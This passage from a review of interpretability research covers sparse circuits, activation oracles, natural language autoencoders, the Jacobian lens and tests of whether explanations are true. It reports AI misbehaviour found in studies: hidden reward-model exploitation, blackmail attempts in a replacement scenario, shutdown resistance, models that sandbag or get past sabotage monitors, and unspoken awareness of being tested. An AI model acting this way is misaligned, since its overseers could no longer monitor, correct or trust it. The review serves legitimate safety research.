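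They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 small tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15, or a typical probability of about 86% for the right token. During this search, everything outside the circuit was fixed at its average activation. The resulting circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model (one whose weights are mostly non-zero, as is usual) that predicted code equally well.

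The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list too early. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Few interpretability results have led to correct predictions of failures on new inputs, as this one did.

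The three circuits studied closely were chosen because they looked simple, and each still took about a day of a researcher's work. Circuits for more complex tasks included nodes with several meanings. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this analysis to single weights and reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero ones have their own meaning, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

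Weight-sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser gives simpler circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve both, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect weight-sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

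They therefore also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside "bridges" that translate activations between the two models at every layer. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on colons worked less well. If bridges work on larger models, researchers might train a sparse model to explain one important behaviour, such as deception, without explaining everything else.

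*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits the number of active neurons instead of the weights. Its five-layer model was trained on short children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight strongest can be active on any token. GPT-4o-mini described a random sample of neurons, and its descriptions predicted when those neurons would fire with an accuracy of 0.866, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Descriptions of neurons in a dense model that predicted the next word equally well scored 0.605. On 14 of 15 test prompts, a circuit of 50 or fewer neurons gave the next word at least 95% of the probability that the full model gave it. The median circuit had 12 neurons.

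The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as a dense model with equal loss. From 35 models with different widths and limits on active neurons, Korznikov and colleagues estimated that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to eight requires layers about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. That increase is modest, but the models were trained on children's stories, which are very easy text, and the estimate may not hold for a large general-purpose model.

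Because the researchers know exactly which neurons this model uses, they can check whether other tools find them. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's true output vector and the closest one found was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. This supports the choice of transcoders for circuit tracing. However, the transcoder had almost the same form as the layer it was imitating, so it could in principle have matched every neuron perfectly, an advantage it does not have on ordinary layers in large models.

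### A web agent that invents buttons

Most of these circuits come from short prompts that researchers chose. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tried to explain a more realistic error. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, carry out tasks on live websites. At each step, the model received a list of the actions available on the page, but 32.6% of the 2,071 actions it chose were not on the list. For example, when asked to find a particular car, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't there.

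Before the model had written anything, a linear probe could predict these errors from the end of the prompt with an AUC of 0.80. Steering with a probe's direction corrected up to 85% of the errors and turned 7% of valid actions into errors. At those rates, the share of invalid actions would fall from about 33% to about 10%. But steering became much less effective when the researchers changed the action list from JSON format to a numbered list, apparently because the direction had captured something about the format as well as the error.

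Searching for the components responsible for the errors was less successful. Strengthening or weakening the best combination of attention heads and feed-forward layers fixed only 8.9% of errors and broke 2.4% of valid actions, which would barely change the overall error rate. Disrupting single components could make the model fail, but it then produced meaningless strings, whereas its natural errors were plausible actions such as using a search box. A ready-made SAE yielded no features clearly related to the problem.

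Patching is also hard to apply to an agent. It needs two prompts that differ in one controlled way, like the ones about France and Italy, but valid and invalid actions usually come from different pages, tasks and histories. Aghzal and colleagues tried to make matched pairs by deleting the action the model had correctly chosen. The model then invented an action only 38% of the time, and after one step the two sessions had diverged too far to compare. The source of the model's information also varied, because in about half of the valid steps it had used the same page element before and could copy it from its own history when the researchers corrupted the list.

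Aghzal and colleagues used simpler tools than attribution graphs, so their results don't show that circuit tracing would fail on the same errors. But circuit tracing would face some of the same difficulties. The choice of action depends on which parts of a long prompt the model attends to, and each graph explains only one token, while a session in this study could last ten steps.

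## Translating activations into words

An attribution graph can take a trained person hours to read, and features and neurons need labels before anyone can use them. Several methods that became prominent in late 2025 and 2026 skip these steps and produce words directly from an activation. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders do the translation with a language model, and the Jacobian lens does it with one matrix per layer.

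| Method | Input | Training signal | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | One or more activations and a question | Questions with known answers | An answer in words |
| Natural language autoencoder | One activation | How well a second model can rebuild the activation from the description | A description of several short paragraphs |
| Jacobian lens | One activation | None, because researchers calculate the matrix from the model itself | A ranked list of tokens |

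### Asking questions about activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models to answer questions about activations. Each oracle starts as a copy of the model it is meant to explain. Its prompt contains the layer number, a placeholder token for each activation and a question, such as whether the sentiment is positive. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each activation $v$ to the residual stream $h$ at its placeholder:

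$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The double bars mean a vector's length, so the oracle receives the activation's direction but not its original length. It then writes an answer as usual.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about the instructions a model had received, such as to talk like a pirate, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the activations. The correct answer always came from the text, so nobody had to know what the activations meant. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took only 10 GPU-hours.

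One test used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Karvonen and colleagues recorded activations on prompts that didn't contain the word, then asked the oracle what the word was. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. With a model that followed hidden, encoded instructions, the scores were 59% and 52%. The oracles had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model, so what they learned generalized beyond their training tasks. But researchers can also extract secrets without activations, for example by having the model complete a message that begins "The secret is". The oracles matched or beat the best of these methods on two of the three kinds of secret.

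An oracle can also be right for the wrong reason. It might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text. When asked whether a film review is positive, for example, an oracle that reconstructs the review will give the same answer as one that reads the model's assessment. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that this makes oracles hard to evaluate. The secret-word test is less prone to this problem because the word isn't in the text.

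### From activation to text and back

Oracles answer only the questions people think to ask, and each question contains clues the oracle can use to guess the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't use questions. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it encodes an activation as text instead of a list of feature activations. Slava Chalnev invented the method independently at about the same time, according to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*.

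An NLA consists of two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from, reads the description and produces an estimate $\hat h$. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

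where $\bar h$ is the average activation and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many activations. Always guessing $\bar h$ scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Anthropic's NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning and receives a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller reconstruction error. This reward does not require the text to be readable. Untrained copies wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation. In early runs without this step, some descriptions became garbled even as the reconstruction improved. A good reconstruction score therefore does not guarantee that the words mean what they seem to mean.

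To check whether the two models had developed a private code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. These changes made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. The researchers expect that a code would probably appear with enough further training.

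The most convincing result came from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one transcript, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and before the prompt gave any plausible reason to. This made the researchers suspect that somebody had translated the prompts of some training examples into English but left the responses in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is better evidence than a sensible-sounding description, because the NLA led the researchers to a specific guess that they could check without it.

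They also repeated the experiment with the carrot and rabbit couplet, this time on Opus 4.6. At the end of the first line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited it to mention a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The model then ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some of its lines made little sense.

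In another test, AI agents had to find out what was wrong with the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in reward models. Agents with an NLA could identify the hidden aim without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. However, the result depended on the layer, and descriptions from NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual quirks but not the reward models behind them.

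### Unspoken suspicion of a test

Anthropic also used NLAs to look for signs of test awareness that Opus 4.6 didn't put in writing. For each transcript, the researchers generated descriptions at 50 random tokens of the model's response and counted the transcript as "aware" if any description clearly referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it might be in a test. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the model for coding, two counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

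That low figure is reassuring because if descriptions wrongly mentioned a test at even 1% of tokens, independently of one another, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would have at least one such error among 50 tokens. The measure also rose when the researchers steered the model towards awareness of testing and fell when they steered it away, as expected. Rewriting the evaluations to be more realistic lowered the measure or left it the same.

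The measure can also miss a model's awareness of being tested when the model states it in writing. In a scenario where a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement, the NLA detected suspicion less often than Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test. The NLA's descriptions did not mention the suspicion even right next to such a statement. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly a model believes that it is being tested.

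### When the translator makes things up

NLA descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while the reconstruction kept improving.

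These checks cover only claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the text. A claim that the model feels manipulated cannot be checked this way, so *How robust are natural language autoencoders* calls explanations plausible or implausible and avoids calling the implausible ones false.

A verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could draw conclusions that the activation doesn't contain. Suppose an activation encodes only that an engineer is having an affair and plans to replace the AI. A verbalizer might recognise this as a typical safety test and write that the model suspects it is being tested, even if the model doesn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that an NLA is less able to do this than a model that sees the whole transcript, because it receives only a single activation.

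Activation oracles have the same weakness, and the question they are given can make it worse. When the team turned its verbalizers into oracles, rewording a question shifted the scores by up to 10 points. When asked why a model had answered a request about electronic locks as it did, one oracle produced a fabricated explanation about memorable brand names.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, translates activations into words without a second language model. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. An older technique, the logit lens, treats a middle-layer activation as though it came from the last layer and multiplies it by the model's output matrix. This works badly in earlier layers, where the model represents information differently. The J-lens first converts the activation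 into the form used at the last layer, then multiplies it by the output matrix.

To find the conversion, the researchers calculate how a tiny change to the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would change the final stream at that position or a later one, $t'$. The matrix of these rates of change is called a Jacobian. They average it over positions and 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \operatorname{average}\left(\frac{\partial h_L^{(t')}}{\partial h_\ell^{(t)}}\right), \qquad z = \text{norm}\big(J_\ell\,h_\ell^{(t)}\big), \qquad p = \text{softmax}(W_U\,z).$$

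Here $L$ is the last layer, $W_U$ is the output matrix, "norm" is the model's usual rescaling before it, and $p$ holds one score for each token in the vocabulary. If a small push in some direction makes "spider" more likely in one context and equally less likely in another, the two effects cancel out, but an effect that holds across most contexts remains. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later, even if it doesn't say them this time.

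Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The lens shows "spider" at the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each token has its own direction in the lens, so Gurnee and colleagues could measure how much "spider" and how much "ant" the activation contained and swap the two amounts. The model then answered 6. On 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer that fit the swapped-in concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

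In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer directly, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This is evidence against the possibility that the "ant" direction simply contains some of "6", since swapping the animals should then work at the same layers as swapping the numbers. Neel Nanda, whom Anthropic asked to review the work, found the interventions on intermediate steps more compelling than the readouts. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, however, Nanda also reports a reproduction on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B in which swapping the answer sometimes worked about as well as swapping the intermediate step, so the intermediate direction may contain part of the answer for some prompts.

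### The workspace claim

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the concepts found by the lens form a workspace. The term comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. They claim that models have something that functions similarly, but take no position on whether models have experiences.

Part of the evidence is that a small share of the activation has a large effect on the model's answers. No more than about 25 of the lens's token directions are usually active at once, and together they account for at most 10% of the variance in activations. The researchers split vectors for particular concepts into a part made of lens directions, with 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. They asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping the lens part for that of another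 item put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, scaled to the same strength, did so in 5%.

The workspace also seems to matter for some tasks and not others. When the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the lens, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it went on in fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest lens directions at each token, over a wide range of layers, brought accuracy on two-step questions close to zero and hardly affected sentiment classification. (The researchers spared words that the model was about to say.)

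Some concepts in the workspace would interest a safety auditor. Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. Its reply ignored them without comment, but while it was reading them the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". In a blackmail scenario, the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from Sonnet 4.5. The model then wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of responses, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail 13 times in 180 runs, up from 0.

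This agrees with Anthropic's earlier steering experiments on the same model, but Nanda points out a more mundane explanation. Removing those directions may just stop the model from writing words such as "fake", and a model that hasn't written that it is in a test may then behave differently. The swaps in the spider example avoid this problem because they change an answer the model gives immediately.

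The lens can also miss information the model is using. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with fixed-width lines, it broke them at about the right place, but numbers appeared in the readout only when the researchers asked about the length of a line. Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practised misbehaviour might also bypass the workspace, so a readout with no sign of misbehaviour does not prove that the model has good intentions.

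### Spurious tokens and the J++ lens

J-lens readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and even in the middle layers some of the top tokens make no sense to the researchers. The lens can show only single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also doesn't show how concepts relate to one another, so a list containing "engineer", "threat" and "AI" would not reveal who was threatening whom.

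The J-lens may also work less well on small models. *J-Lens*, a post on a failed replication with GPT-2, reports that the lens did worse than the logit lens at every layer tested. This is only weak evidence against Anthropic's results, because the reported fits used at most 150 text sequences, compared with about 1,000 in the original, and GPT-2 is far smaller than the Claude models.

In October 2026, Anthropic described the J++ lens, an improved version of the J-lens from a project in its fellows programme. The original J-lens gives every source position equal weight, although some have very noisy gradients. The J++ lens groups the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each cluster and combines them with learned weights into one matrix per layer, as in the original. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts.

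The J++ lens also uses a method from another variant, the R-lens. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the R-lens treats some of the model's non-linear factors as constants when calculating derivatives, which gives cleaner readouts in early layers without changing the model's ordinary computation. The J++ lens also filters out known spurious tokens. In Anthropic's tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens, though the company describes this result as preliminary.

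Better readouts still may not beat simpler methods. A commenter on Nanda's review used a J-lens for Qwen2.5 7B to detect when a model was silently following a hint. The lens scored 0.746 and a method based on word counts scored 0.690, a smaller lead than the commenter had required in advance. The lens stayed near chance on control inputs with no hidden behaviour, so it didn't find concealment where there was none.

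These tools also don't explain how a model computes what they find. Nanda separates methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithms, and places the J-lens in the first group. The lens can show "spider" without revealing which components computed it from "spins webs". NLAs have the same limitation. In one test, a rigged calculator gave Opus 4.6 the answer 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had already computed the sum. The researchers then used an attribution graph to confirm that the model relied more on its own earlier answer than on the calculator's.

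### Why companies want these tools

Reading a model's chain of thought is usually much easier than translating its activations, and it was enough to explain most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance to shutdown. But it works only when the model writes down the reasoning that matters. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released that September, reports that Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra is better at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

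OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and in other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. The evasion results come mainly from tests in which the model was told to evade. Still, OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought.

The decline seems to extend beyond unusually short answers. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation, which reports lower monitorability "across most output token lengths". According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the release, Astra can do much more than Sol without writing any reasoning. OpenAI attributes little or none of the decline to recurrent depth, a technique that runs activations through the same layers repeatedly, although another commentary, *GPT-6 Astra*, expresses doubt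 about this. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview also includes opaque reasoning among the capabilities relevant to that model's risk.

The J-lens experiments suggest that a model holds some of its unwritten reasoning in its workspace. Removing the strongest lens directions from Sonnet 4.5 hurt its performance on school maths problems much more when it had to answer at once than when it could write out the steps. Gurnee and colleagues infer that writing lets a model write down what it would otherwise have to hold in its workspace. If so, the lens may reveal more when a model writes less, at least where the intermediate steps have names.

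The compute these tools need limits which of them can replace reading the chain of thought. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so running it on more than about 10,000 tokens of a transcript is impractical. A J-lens readout takes one matrix multiplication per layer before the usual output step, so a company could run it on far more text and use the NLA only for passages that look suspicious.

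## How to tell whether an explanation is true

A description such as "this feature detects deception" can sound convincing and still be wrong. Nobody has a list of a model's true mechanisms to check it against, so researchers rely on indirect tests, each of which can mislead. They check whether an explanation predicts what the model does on new inputs, whether interventions have the effects it implies, and whether the same method finds an equally good explanation where there is nothing to explain, as in an untrained network.

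### New inputs

A small circuit whose outputs match the full model's on 1,000 prompts might still differ from it on the next one. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) combined a circuit and the full network into one larger network, then used verification software to prove that the two outputs stayed within a set distance of each other for every input in a continuous region. Circuits found by the usual sampling methods stopped matching the network after even tiny changes to the input. The networks they tested were image classifiers. The method is harder to apply to language models because a prompt can't vary continuously the way a pixel's brightness can.

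New inputs are most useful when rival explanations predict different outputs for them. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives the example of a model that judges whether a price lies between two numbers. If the model compares the numbers, it should also judge prices in Turkish lira correctly, but it may not if it has only learned patterns in dollar prices. The paper cites a study in which locating an algorithm's variables inside a model helped researchers predict which variants of a task the model would get right.

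Even perfect predictions of the output don't show that the model follows the steps in the explanation, so researchers also intervene on those steps.

### Parts with a backup

Interventions can fail to reveal a cause when a model does the same thing in two places. If the model's output is the larger of two signals, $a$ and $b$, and both are 5, lowering either one alone leaves the output at 5.

| Change | Output |
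|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| Set $a$ to 0 | 5 |
| Set $b$ to 0 | 5 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 |
| Raise $a$ to 8 | 8 |

When two components can each compensate for the loss of the other, a researcher who removes one at a time will conclude that neither matters, although together they determine the output. Removing both shows the mistake, but a model with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs to test, and some backups may involve three or more components.

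Keeping only one signal is misleading too, because either $a$ or $b$ alone gives the right output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on statistical standards for the field, analyses a similar case. Two components, A and B, both copy the same input, which is 0 or 1, and the model outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the model's output perfectly, and so does one with only B. Choosing the smaller circuit doesn't help, because the two are the same size.

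The solution is to force a component to a value it wouldn't normally have. When the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the model outputs 1. The circuit with only B wrongly predicts 0 because it leaves out A. Only the circuit with both components predicts all such cases correctly. Raising $a$ to 8 in the table works the same way.

Large models also have backups, and researchers call the resulting compensation the "hydra effect". In the example with A and B, we know which interventions to try. In a large model, a backup may work only in some contexts, and nobody has a general way to find the interventions that would reveal it.

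*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applied such formal tests to six published circuits, checking whether each circuit preserved the behaviour it was meant to explain, whether the behaviour was confined to it, and whether it had any unnecessary parts. Circuits built into a model by hand did well, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees. The tests therefore seem to work when a model has a clean circuit, but trained models may often not have one.

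### Random networks as a control

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has a similar problem, and that correcting for the number of tests solves only the easy cases. Probes can do well even on networks with random weights. A random network still responds fairly consistently to the word "awful", so its activations carry information about which words are in the text. A probe can then learn from labelled examples that film reviews containing "awful" tend to be negative, although the network has learned nothing about films or opinions.

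The paper therefore compares a probe's score on the trained model with its scores on $B$ randomised copies, using the p-value

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as well}}{B + 1}.$$

If three of 100 random copies match the trained model, $p = 4/101$, or about 0.04.

Comparing probes on a trained model with probes on random copies of it changed the results a good deal. Probes for positive and negative film reviews beat guessing at every layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, but at no layer did they significantly beat probes on the random copies. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, significantly beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers. In a third experiment, probes on Pythia 160M predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The starting vectors of the tokens already explained about 45% of the variance.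 Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%, and the trained model's last layers did clearly better than the random ones. So the trained layers contribute to the model's representation of geography, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

This test shows whether the trained layers add anything, which matters if someone claims that the model has *computed* the property. The information can be present even when the test is failed, because much of what a probe needs to recognise a noun is already in the word itself.

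SAEs should also be tested on models with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters to SAEs trained on versions of those models with random weights. For each SAE, a language model labelled 100 features and then used the labels to judge which tokens activated them. In the largest model, the scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random versions. Scores fell almost to chance when the trained model received new random noise in place of every token's vector, so that a repeated word had a different vector each time. This suggests that the features of random models get good labels because words recur.

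The label scores did not capture one difference between the trained and random models. Features in random models tended to fire on one or a few particular tokens at every layer, while features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they represented more abstract concepts.

SAEs may still find something real despite these results. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may preserve structure already present in language, in which case the SAE describes the network correctly but reveals nothing the network learned. The scores of trained and random models also differed more when the models were small. Heap and colleagues also cite a chess experiment in which SAEs found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

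### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even when an explanation passes every test, competing explanations may be equally good. Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, they found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even when they considered only circuits that were faithful and minimal. They also found that several different algorithms could match one network equally well.

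Part of the trouble is that a circuit can be "minimal" in several senses. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. Its six components compute

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = 0.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of two values is 1. The network combines all six components with $\oplus$. Equal values cancel, so the output is always $x_2$. Every circuit in this table reproduces that output.

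| Kind of minimality | What must break the circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component | $v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any component or group of components | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | As above, and no smaller circuit works | $v_1$ |

Someone who found the circuit made of $v_2$ and $v_4$ could not remove anything further, and would report that the network compares its inputs and then uses $x_1$ to undo the comparison. Someone who found $v_1$ would report that the network copies $x_2$. Both circuits are correct on every input, yet they share no components.

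If we prefer the simplest explanation, we choose $v_1$ here, but this doesn't break the earlier tie between A and B. Common ways of scoring circuits have similar problems. In *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics*, Niels and Iván show that a circuit can count as faithful, complete and minimal even when a smaller circuit also meets all three criteria. They also found incomplete circuits that became complete when they removed components.

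### Matching a network to any algorithm

In other explanations, researchers claim that a model carries out a particular algorithm. They often test this with causal abstraction, which requires interventions on the model to have the same effects as the matching interventions on the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that a model can easily pass this test.

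In one task, a sentence introduces two friends, Juana and Kristi, and later says that Kristi gave something to someone. The model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. The algorithm then outputs the other name.

Researchers have to find this variable in the model's activations $h$. They train a reversible map $\phi$ that converts $h$ to a new list of numbers, and reserve part of the list for the variable. While the model processes an original sentence, they replace that part with its value from another sentence, then apply $\phi^{-1}$ to convert the list back to activations. If the giver was named second in the original sentence and first in the other, the algorithm's answer changes, and the model's answer should change too. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after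 which the model gives the algorithm's answer.

Researchers usually allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues proved that without this restriction, a map exists between any network and any algorithm for its task, provided that

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can;
- no layer loses information about the input;
- every layer can still lead to any of the possible outputs;
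- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, if every input produces different activations, a complicated enough map can act as a lookup table that returns whatever value the algorithm requires.

In practice, flexible non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy even on Pythia models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. Linear maps came close to this only once a model had been fully trained, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own.

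The 100% score was for sentences that were not in the map's training data. But when Sutter and colleagues tested it on sentences whose names were also absent from that data, accuracy was low. So a false explanation can pass a test on new inputs if those inputs are new only in unimportant ways.

Geiger and colleagues accept the proof and compare it to older philosophical arguments that almost any physical object can count as running any program. They grant that the network implements every such algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map gives control over the output. But they deny that all these algorithms explain the network well, since a good explanation should help us predict what it will do in new circumstances. They also say that, so far, nobody has found a variable of this kind that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. If so, researchers have missed little by insisting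 on linear maps. But linearity remains an assumption about how models store information, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be.

### Treating explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers treat explanations as statistical estimates. They would first state which questions an explanation $e$ is supposed to answer, what form it may take, and how they will measure its errors. The best explanation is then the one with the lowest average error over the questions $q$:

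$$L(e) = \operatorname{average}_{q}\; D\big(\text{model's answer to } q,\ \text{answer that } e \text{ predicts}\big).$$

A question might be "what would the output be if we set this component to zero?", and $D$ measures how far apart the two answers are. If several explanations have about the same error, researchers should report all of them. For A and B, researchers who had only the model's ordinary outputs should report that either component is enough. Asking what happens when A is forced to 1 would narrow the answer down.

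Researchers should also report how much an explanation depends on the examples used to find it. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes how replacing the examples with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, much as rephrasing a sentence can change its SAE features. One way to measure this dependence is to draw many random samples from the prompts, repeat the circuit search on each, and count how often each component appears in the circuit.

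Much of this testing takes little compute. Researchers can reuse stored activations, and 20 random controls are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses.

Some researchers would reply that better methods will solve these problems without new statistical standards. The paper answers that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines for SAEs, were themselves statistical fixes that researchers introduced one at a time. Researchers who believe that a network runs one particular algorithm, and that the goal is to find it, still need evidence that rules out the alternatives. The proposal can't supply that evidence. It also doesn't stop researchers from choosing questions that favour their preferred explanation, but it lets readers see which questions they chose.

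### How hard it is to find a circuit

A network with 50 components has more than a quadrillion ($10^{15}$) possible circuits, too many to try one by one. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows that for many versions of the search problem, no algorithm can be efficient on every network unless widely held beliefs in complexity theory are false. This is true even of simple feed-forward networks, and often even if an approximate answer would do.

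Such results concern the hardest possible networks and don't show that trained language models are among them. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is also intractable in the worst case, but software has found exact solutions to real examples with thousands of cities.

Researchers can also accept a circuit that meets a weaker standard of minimality. Hadad and colleagues compare how many times an algorithm must check whether a candidate circuit is faithful. With $n$ components, it can find a quasi-minimal circuit in about $\log n$ checks and a locally minimal one in at most about $n^2$. For 1,000 components, that is about ten checks for the first and up to about a million for the second. Each check may be slow if it requires a proof. These circuits can also contain many unnecessary components, as the toy network showed.

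Approximate methods are faster still. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents one whose running time grows roughly with the square of the number of places in the model it examines. Researchers would still have to test the circuit it finds, because speed doesn't guarantee that the circuit is right.

### Whether features are real parts

All these tests assume that a model has parts an explanation can refer to. Work on SAEs encourages this view by suggesting that a model builds the meaning of "king" from features such as masculine, royal and leader. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, contrasts this account of meaning with holism, the view that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words.

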